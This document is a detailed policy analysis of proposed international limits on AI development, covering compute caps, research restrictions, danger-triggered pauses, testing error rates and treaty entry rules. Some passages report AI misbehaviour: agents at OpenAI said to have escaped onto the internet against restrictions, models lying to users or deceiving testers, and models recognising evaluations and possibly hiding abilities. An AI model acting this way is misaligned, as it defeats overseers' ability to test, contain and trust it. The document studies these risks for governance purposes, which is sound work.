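By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is three times the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the cap, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B five times, and GPT-4 more than ten times. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded ten times the cap. Frontier companies would have to limit new training runs to a small fraction of the size of their previous ones.

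Arms control offers precedents for setting limits below what states already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The precedent is weaker for AI because admirals knew what a battleship could do, while Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. They chose a low cap because they think setting it too high would do far more damage than setting it too low.

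### How a fixed cap loses its force

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year, then after *t* years a training run will do what one 3^*t* times as large does today. After three years the factor is 27, so a run at the 10^24 cap would match one at 2.7 × 10^25 today.

By the same calculation, a developer three years from now would need only about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP (10^24 ÷ 27) to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. The last column of the table below shows how long that computation would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay outside a monitored facility.

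| Years from now | A run at the cap matches this run today | Compute needed to match 10^24 FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, training a model that the agreement bans today would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so developers could do it without asking permission.

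Algorithmic progress has already weakened some of the proposed caps. If states had adopted Miotti and Wasil's cap in late 2023 and never revised it, it would now permit models about as capable as Bilge's far looser cap would have permitted at the start. Scher and colleagues chose their cap with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. Sixteen months of progress at the usual pace makes a training run about 4.3 times as effective. A developer who obeyed the cap today could therefore probably train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1, which the cap would have ruled out in August 2025.

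The threefold figure is an average, and progress comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, which is close to two years of progress at the average rate.

States could respond by lowering the cap every year, which both drafts allow, but the limit on chips would have to fall too. A limit of sixteen H100s would drop to five after one year, fewer than two after two years, about half a chip after three and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then inspectors would need to monitor ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

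### Restricting research

Their alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. The agreement would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. The restrictions would also cover better manufacturing methods for AI chips and more efficient chip designs. The draft counts chips by computing power, so faster chips would not loosen the limit, but more efficient chips draw less electricity and are easier to hide.

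The technical body would sort restricted research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that is banned. States would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Researchers could still apply AI to particular problems such as drug discovery or climate modelling, provided the work did not advance general capabilities.

These restrictions could help without working perfectly. If they slowed the fall in the compute needed for a given capability from threefold to one-and-a-half-fold a year, a training run at the cap would after three years match a run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP today, instead of 2.7 × 10^25. Sudden breakthroughs are harder to guard against. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing a new approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. If the approach needed little compute, the cap would not restrict it.

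A more awkward problem is that AI may do the research. The draft leaves existing models running, and in August 2025 its drafters thought it was not obvious that those models could do much to speed up work on superintelligence. That judgement looks weaker now that models can complete much longer software tasks. If models that are already legal can invent better algorithms, inspectors will have to check what people use those models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

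### Six stages to the first day

The limits would apply from the first day of the agreement, but the agreement would begin only in the fourth stage of the six-stage sequence that Scher and colleagues sketch in an appendix. They offer the sequence as one possible path, without recommending it.

The plan begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries would start tracking chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test methods of checking them. The agreement would take effect only after that. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems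 and, eventually, building superintelligence.

The staged route is more politically plausible than an overnight halt, but it weakens the case for urgency that motivates the draft. The companion draft advised against smaller first steps on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand and might not become clearer before it was too late. The arithmetic partly supports this view. If the first three stages took three years and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, the cap of 10^24 FLOP would be 27 times weaker by the time it took effect. Negotiators who wanted the original protection would have to set the cap at about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP instead. MIRI responds to doubts about political will by pointing out that it can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. Governments might then skip the early stages, and a finished draft would be useful.

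### Whether the limit has to come before the evidence

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training according to what a model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

An episode from August 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, cites this announcement along with a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. ControlAI wants a ban and chose its example accordingly. Still, OpenAI already had the model and had neither found the danger nor ruled it out. Work on that model could have continued under a treaty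 that halts development only after a danger is found.

The argument supports having a cap better than it supports any particular one. If nobody can predict abilities from compute, nobody can be sure that 10^24 FLOP is safe either. The figure rests on experience, because developers have trained many models at around that scale without a catastrophe. But the same is true of much larger models, so by this reasoning states could instead cap training at the largest size anyone has tried.

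The lower cap, set 27 times below the frontier, gives about three years before better algorithms make up the difference. How much of that margin the world needs depends on how well the research restrictions would hold and how much harm an overshoot would do. Scher and colleagues have a view on both questions but no measurements, and a government that trusted the restrictions more could reasonably accept a higher cap.

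### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A much smaller chance might still justify a halt, but it would less obviously justify one lasting decades, during which patients would go without whatever medicine better AI might have produced.

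The exceptions for medicine and other narrow uses only partly answer this objection, because the cap still restricts general-purpose models, which may provide many benefits. The line between narrow and general systems is also blurry, since a large language model trained to diagnose patients is both a medical tool and a general system.

The proposal calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and the precedents it cites show why. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Until 1996, the United States also used its arms export rules to restrict private work on encryption. In the mildest precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists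 voluntarily agreed not to attempt certain dangerous genetic experiments.

The burden also depends on which researchers are counted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for states to plausibly track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a ban on publishing and teaching would affect many of them too.

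Governments could abuse the powers such an agreement needs, which include registering chips, monitoring training and interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built and controlled a superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. Only those who think this outcome is fairly likely will find that argument persuasive, whereas the monitoring would begin at once.

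Recent events suggest that governments can interfere with AI developers without a treaty. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' flagship products with little warning, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). A published compute limit would leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions. The MIRI draft sets one at 10^24 FLOP, but an American or Chinese inspector could refuse any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the draft does not restrict their reasons.

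Another view is that the effort should go into withstanding AI's harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, society has time to adapt, and a halt gives up a great deal for little gain. A country can also harden its own hospitals and power grid without China's agreement, and that work still helps if someone breaks a treaty.

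Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies favour the attacker. Defending everyone against an engineered disease may be far harder than making one. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have better tools at first. This is a convincing argument that resilience is insufficient against some weapons, but it doesn't establish that a cap is necessary. The deeper disagreement is about loss of control. Resilience limits the damage that people can do with AI and might contain an AI system that escaped its operators' control, but it offers little protection against a system that can outthink everyone defending against it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in such a system, while Scher and colleagues plan for the case in which it does. The two approaches are compatible in practice,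 and the MIRI stages include work on protecting critical infrastructure.

### The campaign for a ban in 2026

Bilge and Miotti each helped write a treaty in 2023, and by 2026 they were arguing together for a ban at ControlAI. The group's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, compares the risk of extinction with that of nuclear war and asks supporters to press for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The press coverage it displays includes a Guardian report from December 2025 that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Regulation is a weaker demand than prohibition, so those parliamentarians do not necessarily support a ban.

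In the United States, a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders in March 2026 would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which targets AI systems rather than data centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

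The senator's office gave its reasons for the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release of 3 September. The release described more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and broke the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also quoted earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards could not keep up with their models. The bill would replace those voluntary, conditional promises with a legal duty that starts immediately.

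The Sanders proposal has two main parts, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

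The definition of superintelligence is the harder part to apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include human-level AI. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under either wording, the legal duty begins at once, but nobody can enforce the ban until someone has evaluated what a particular system can do. The pause avoids this difficulty by using compute as its measure.

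Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. They are easier to test for than superintelligence, but they may be too common to serve as the test for a ban. Researchers have already caught current models lying to users, so a strict reading could cover products on sale today.

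The pause's compute threshold is ten times higher than the MIRI cap. An American company could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used. The sponsors' summary also lists no restrictions on research into algorithms, so if the pause lasted a long time, the threshold would become less effective at the rate set out above.

As a domestic law, the bill would create no obligations between states, but it would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without a deal abroad. According to Roll Call, he argued that no other industry sets its own rules based on how much risk it will accept. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't address competition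 from Chinese developers, who are only months behind.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti also considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had told the UN the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States meant to keep its lead.

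Even some advocates of tighter control did not ask for development to stop on the first day. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wanted an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

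## Restrictions that start when a danger is found

A restriction that starts when a danger is found lets developers keep training until then, so it protects people only as well as testing detects dangers. An agreement that relies on this kind of restriction has to settle what testers measure, who tests, what result counts as too dangerous, who must act on it, and how fast.

### The parts of a trigger

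Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model gains a dangerous ability must have particular safeguards in place, and delay release or further training until they are. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example in detail. Karnofsky has a stake in the idea because he helped develop it in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president.

In the example, the dangerous ability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. "Substantial" might mean more than 10%, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer of such a model would have to stop determined users from getting this advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights.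 A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even store it.

Nobody can measure that tripwire directly, because the experiment would involve amateurs building a real weapon. The closest substitute is a laboratory trial in which novices, some with the model's help and some without, attempt similar steps on a harmless pathogen. A cheaper method is to have a human expert play the part of the model, see where novices need the most help, and use the transcripts to write quick tests. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, but this gives the least evidence of what a novice could do with the answers.

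Since the quick tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky would leave a buffer and require the safeguards once a model seems close to the tripwire. How large the buffer should be depends on how quickly models improve and how quickly anyone can respond. Anthropic reported that the length of software task its models could complete grew by about 24% a month. At that rate, if institutes tested a model every six months and a government needed two more months to halt training, task length could grow 5.6-fold between the last clean test and the halt. A trigger based on task length would then have to be set at less than a fifth of the level people feared. With monthly tests and a halt within a week, it could be set at about three-quarters of that level.

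### The conditional treaty's procedure

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed uses the compute threshold only as a first filter. AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they could add other measures. Ideally, the rules would cover both military and civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty does not exempt an international laboratory.

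The audits above the threshold would cover a developer's models, security and governance. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approved and with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check whether outsiders can steal the model, whether the company manages risk properly, and whether it has a culture in which staff put safety first. International inspectors already assess safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff.

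The states must pause a model if it poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. A failed security or governance audit does not trigger this duty, so a company with poor security could apparently keep training a model that seems harmless.

Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause begins only if the institutes determine that it does. If they are unsure, no pause begins, even though they have not been convinced. The proposal also sets no deadline for a state to act, although a training run can last for months and the model may keep improving while ministries discuss what to do.

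It also doesn't put a number on "unacceptable". Barten's 2024 article, also posted on LessWrong as *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, suggested allowing general AI systems with a risk of loss of control below about 0.002% a year, and described this as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites an American goal for reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years, which is five times looser. Either number would be hard to apply. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that advanced AI lacks the historical data and known failure modes that aviation regulators can use to calculate risk.

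One reader of Barten's post summarized the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". That is unfair to the later version, in which institutes would test throughout development, but the main worry is indeed that stopping might not be possible.

### Stopping one developer or all of them

The conditional treaty would pause the model that the institutes found dangerous. But if one company has built such a model, competitors using similar methods are probably close to building one too.

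Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett addressed this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would all resume once they had studied the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. The pause could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or law. Agreements between developers might break competition law, since rivals who jointly stop work can look like a cartel. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid that problem, but a false alarm could still stop a whole industry.

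*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. "Negligible" risk would need no common rules. "Manageable" risk would require a licence, with conditions such as outside safety tests and strong cybersecurity. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems of "tolerable" risk, so for a company this rating would amount to a ban, even though the work could continue at the laboratory. "Unacceptable" risk would bring the ban described earlier.

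Judging a system's risk "unacceptable" requires both an estimate of the risk and a decision about how much risk to accept. Under this design, scientists would make the estimate and governments would make the decision. In practice, the estimate would determine whether a company kept its most valuable product, so the scientists would come under heavy pressure.

| Design | What testers look for | Who tests | What follows |
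|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | Ability to guide a novice to a weapon | Developer at first, with outside auditors later | Developer adds safeguards or withholds the model |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risk in a model above the compute threshold | AI safety institutes and other public bodies | State ensures that work on that model stops |
| Alaga and Schuett | Dangerous capabilities | Developers or a shared auditor | All participating developers pause related work |
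| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Level of global risk | Accredited outside evaluators | State requires a licence, a joint laboratory or a halt |

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a model is restricted depends on who has the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can stop it. He argues that current tests are poorly suited to this, because a model that fails hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Researchers could then work backwards from these to tests that are practical to run.

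Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet, and would accept broader risk assessments for now.

Anthropic's experience shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. In introducing version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, much as Righetti recommended, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Regulators who had to prove danger could not stop these models, while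 developers who had to prove safety might not be able to continue. Anthropic chose to add the safeguards as a precaution.

Developers could meet their burden with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a regulator's limit. For now, developers might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and researchers hope eventually to use mathematical proof. The British institute has published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Once models can carry out such attacks, developers will instead have to show that their safeguards will hold, which is harder.

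Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes demand safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in one respect, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

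A rule that developers must prove safety before continuing is closer to a ban that lifts once they do so than to a restriction that starts when a danger is found. Governments that adopted a conditional treaty to avoid an immediate halt could therefore still cause one if the treaty included such a rule and no developer could meet it.

### How testing errors add up

Nobody has good figures for how often tests of frontier models are wrong, so the numbers here are only illustrations. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, three independent tests will all miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

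Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because testers read the same research, use similar methods and may overlook the same danger. Suppose one dangerous model in ten has a danger that none of the tests can detect, and each test misses one in nine of the others. Each test still catches 80% of dangerous models, but the chance that all three miss one is now:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^3 ≈ 10.1%

That is more than twelve times the earlier rate, and further tests of the same kind could never bring it below 10%. If the tests shared all their errors, three would miss 20%, the same as one.

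Tests also raise false alarms. At a rate of 5%, a single test stops one of every twenty safe models. With three tests, the result depends on how many must raise the alarm before work stops. These figures assume independent errors:

| Work stops if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tests raises the alarm | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two do | 10.4% | 0.7% |
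| All three do | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If institutes in three countries ran the tests and a halt required all three to agree, the treaty would miss almost half of the dangerous models.

Mistaken halts also make up a larger share of all halts when dangerous models are rare. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, testing 1,000 models once will catch eight of the ten dangerous ones and stop about 50 safe ones, so six out of seven halts would be mistakes. Preventing eight catastrophes may justify those mistakes, but a government would see the losses from each halt and could not see the catastrophe it had prevented.

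Barten's limit of 0.002% is very demanding by this arithmetic. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that a dangerous model would escape control within a year. If the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous at the start, it would take four clean results from independent tests to bring the risk just under 0.002%. If the tests share the blind spot described above, no number of clean results would bring the risk below about 0.1%, more than fifty times the limit.

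Because tests have blind spots, Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for PauseAI, would use compute as the main trigger. They would still run broad tests of ability, and would lower the compute threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. An inaccurate test would then set the threshold slightly too high or too low, which is usually less serious than approving a dangerous model. But the threshold would also stop large models that were safe.

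### What became of the companies' own triggers

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. They also promised to assess risks "before and during training", but only "as appropriate", according to *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025). The paper recommends disclosing who tests each model and how many weeks they have to test it.

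Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Those rules do not require every developer to stop at a common threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive is a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

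The promise had been weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI initially disliked the change but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word.

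The new policy kept Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors did. But it removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher and covers models that could compress two years of progress into one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that such shifts are a general problem. According to the post, people writing triggers in 2020 might have called for a pause when AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals, and models have now done such things or come close. Perhaps those triggers would have been badly chosen, since models have deceived testers without causing a catastrophe. But companies have an obvious motive to reach that conclusion just as a trigger is about to be met.

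The condition for OpenAI's most serious trigger was met in 2026. The company's first framework, from 2023, ruled out further development of any model that still rated "critical" after safeguards. In August, OpenAI could not rule out a critical rating for cyberattacks for Astra, which was still unreleased, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards.

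OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the assessment, chose the response and revised the rules. A supporter of if-then commitments could still call this a success, because the company found a danger, disclosed it and added protection. The new monitoring took about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin, which is a substantial amount. There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its testing team, which the company says still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

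Anthropic announced a delay to its latest model even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported on 30 November that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general release, whereas ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Delaying release protects the public from misuse but does not stop the company from using or improving the model.

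In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI and a slower pace overall.

OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further. The first check would cover how well people could monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the threshold should be and how a developer would pass.

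### Dangers that tests can miss

A test works poorly if the model can tell that it is a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can do this, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The study did not show that models hid their abilities when they recognised a test. But a model that did so could fool several institutes at once, which might cause the shared errors in the arithmetic above.

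Testers can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding its abilities. Karnofsky notes that a differently worded prompt, further training or better tools may bring out a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed. A clean result therefore applies only to the model as tested, and institutes would have to test it again as people found new ways to use it.

Dangerous abilities may also appear between reviews. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. At the pace described earlier, the tasks its models can complete become 1.9 to 3.7 times as long in that time. Those figures are averages, and Barten warned that another breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. More frequent tests would help if progress is steady, but could not guarantee warning of a sudden jump.

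Many triggers apply only at release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would never set off a release trigger, even if the model was speeding up development of its successor. Models can also do damage before release. The Hugging Face breach, which preceded OpenAI's rewrite of its rules, was a security incident connected with OpenAI's own model evaluations.

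Companies have begun to address this gap. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models only when the company determines that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic said in October that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be accompanied by measures on the pace of research, and it plans to publish a framework by 15 January 2027. The conditional treaty handles internal models better than a rule that applies only at release, because institutes would test models during development and a pause would stop development.

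### Why governments might still prefer a trigger

If most large models are safe, a trigger blocks much less useful AI than a cap. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a single test would delay one safe model in twenty, while a cap would stop every safe model above the limit. Barten expected people to keep most of AI's benefits, including specialised systems for finding medicines or modelling the climate. If the test is convincing, a restriction based on its result is also easier to defend to the company and the public than one based on compute alone.

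People who disagree about the danger can also sign the same text. Karnofsky argues that someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect the safeguards to start soon, while someone who thinks such models are decades away will expect little more than testing to be required. That agreement may break down when a test first comes back positive, but by then the institutes, the testing methods and the legal duty would already exist, so governments would not have to create them during a crisis.

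The idea has some support in both the United States and China. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, considers testing before release the two countries' strongest point of agreement. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework, developed with the safety organisation Concordia, recommends testing for extreme risks before release. However, it is easier to agree to test than to agree to stop when a danger is found, and the American order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing.

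Triggers have also led to safeguards. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of protections in place in May 2025 at what it called a reasonable cost. Even a pause may cost a company less than it fears. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its November delay. Investors might react differently to a long halt, or to one that rivals ignored.

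A conditional treaty would be much more restrictive if a trigger required safeguards that nobody could yet build. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a treaty required that level of protection, the developer of the first model to set off the trigger would have to wait until governments helped provide it. For models at that level, the treaty would be about as restrictive as the ban its supporters had hoped to avoid.

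## Commitments that depend on what other states do

A government may believe that a model is dangerous and still refuse to stop work on it while a rival continues. Treaties address this worry with participation conditions. A treaty can take effect only once enough states have joined, bind each party only while the others comply, or restrict some trade to members so that states lose by staying out.

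### Minimum numbers for entry into force

Most multilateral treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states ratify them, so that the first states to join do not carry the burden alone. But states that have not ratified can delay the treaty for those that have.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would forbid all nuclear explosions, is the worst case. It takes effect only when it has been ratified by all 44 states named in an annex, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Several nuclear powers insisted on the list so that India, Israel and Pakistan could not test after everyone else had stopped. India objected to a clause that made its consent necessary, refused to sign, and tested in 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching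 the United States.

By the end of 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it was still not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires had not ratified. The states that have ratified may hold conferences to encourage the others, but they cannot drop the requirement. The treaty has still done some good. Its preparatory organisation runs about 300 monitoring stations, and between 1996 and 2025 only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

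An AI treaty could have a much shorter list of required states. Barten's conditional treaty would need at least the United States and China, the two countries that nobody wants to leave out. If only those two were required, two states could block the treaty instead of 44.

Another method is to require a set share of some total rather than the participation of named states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. For AI, the obvious measure is computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in its sample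 of large AI clusters and China about 15%. With those shares, the United States could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself, and the agreement could take effect without any obligations for China. A 90% requirement would need both countries to join.

Negotiators can also limit the damage from a holdout by having states agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it formally takes effect. The GATT, the main agreement on world trade, operated that way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. The United States and China could apply a cap on training from the day they signed. Provisional application is usually easy to end, though, so each would have less assurance that the other would keep to the cap.

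### Trade terms that favour members

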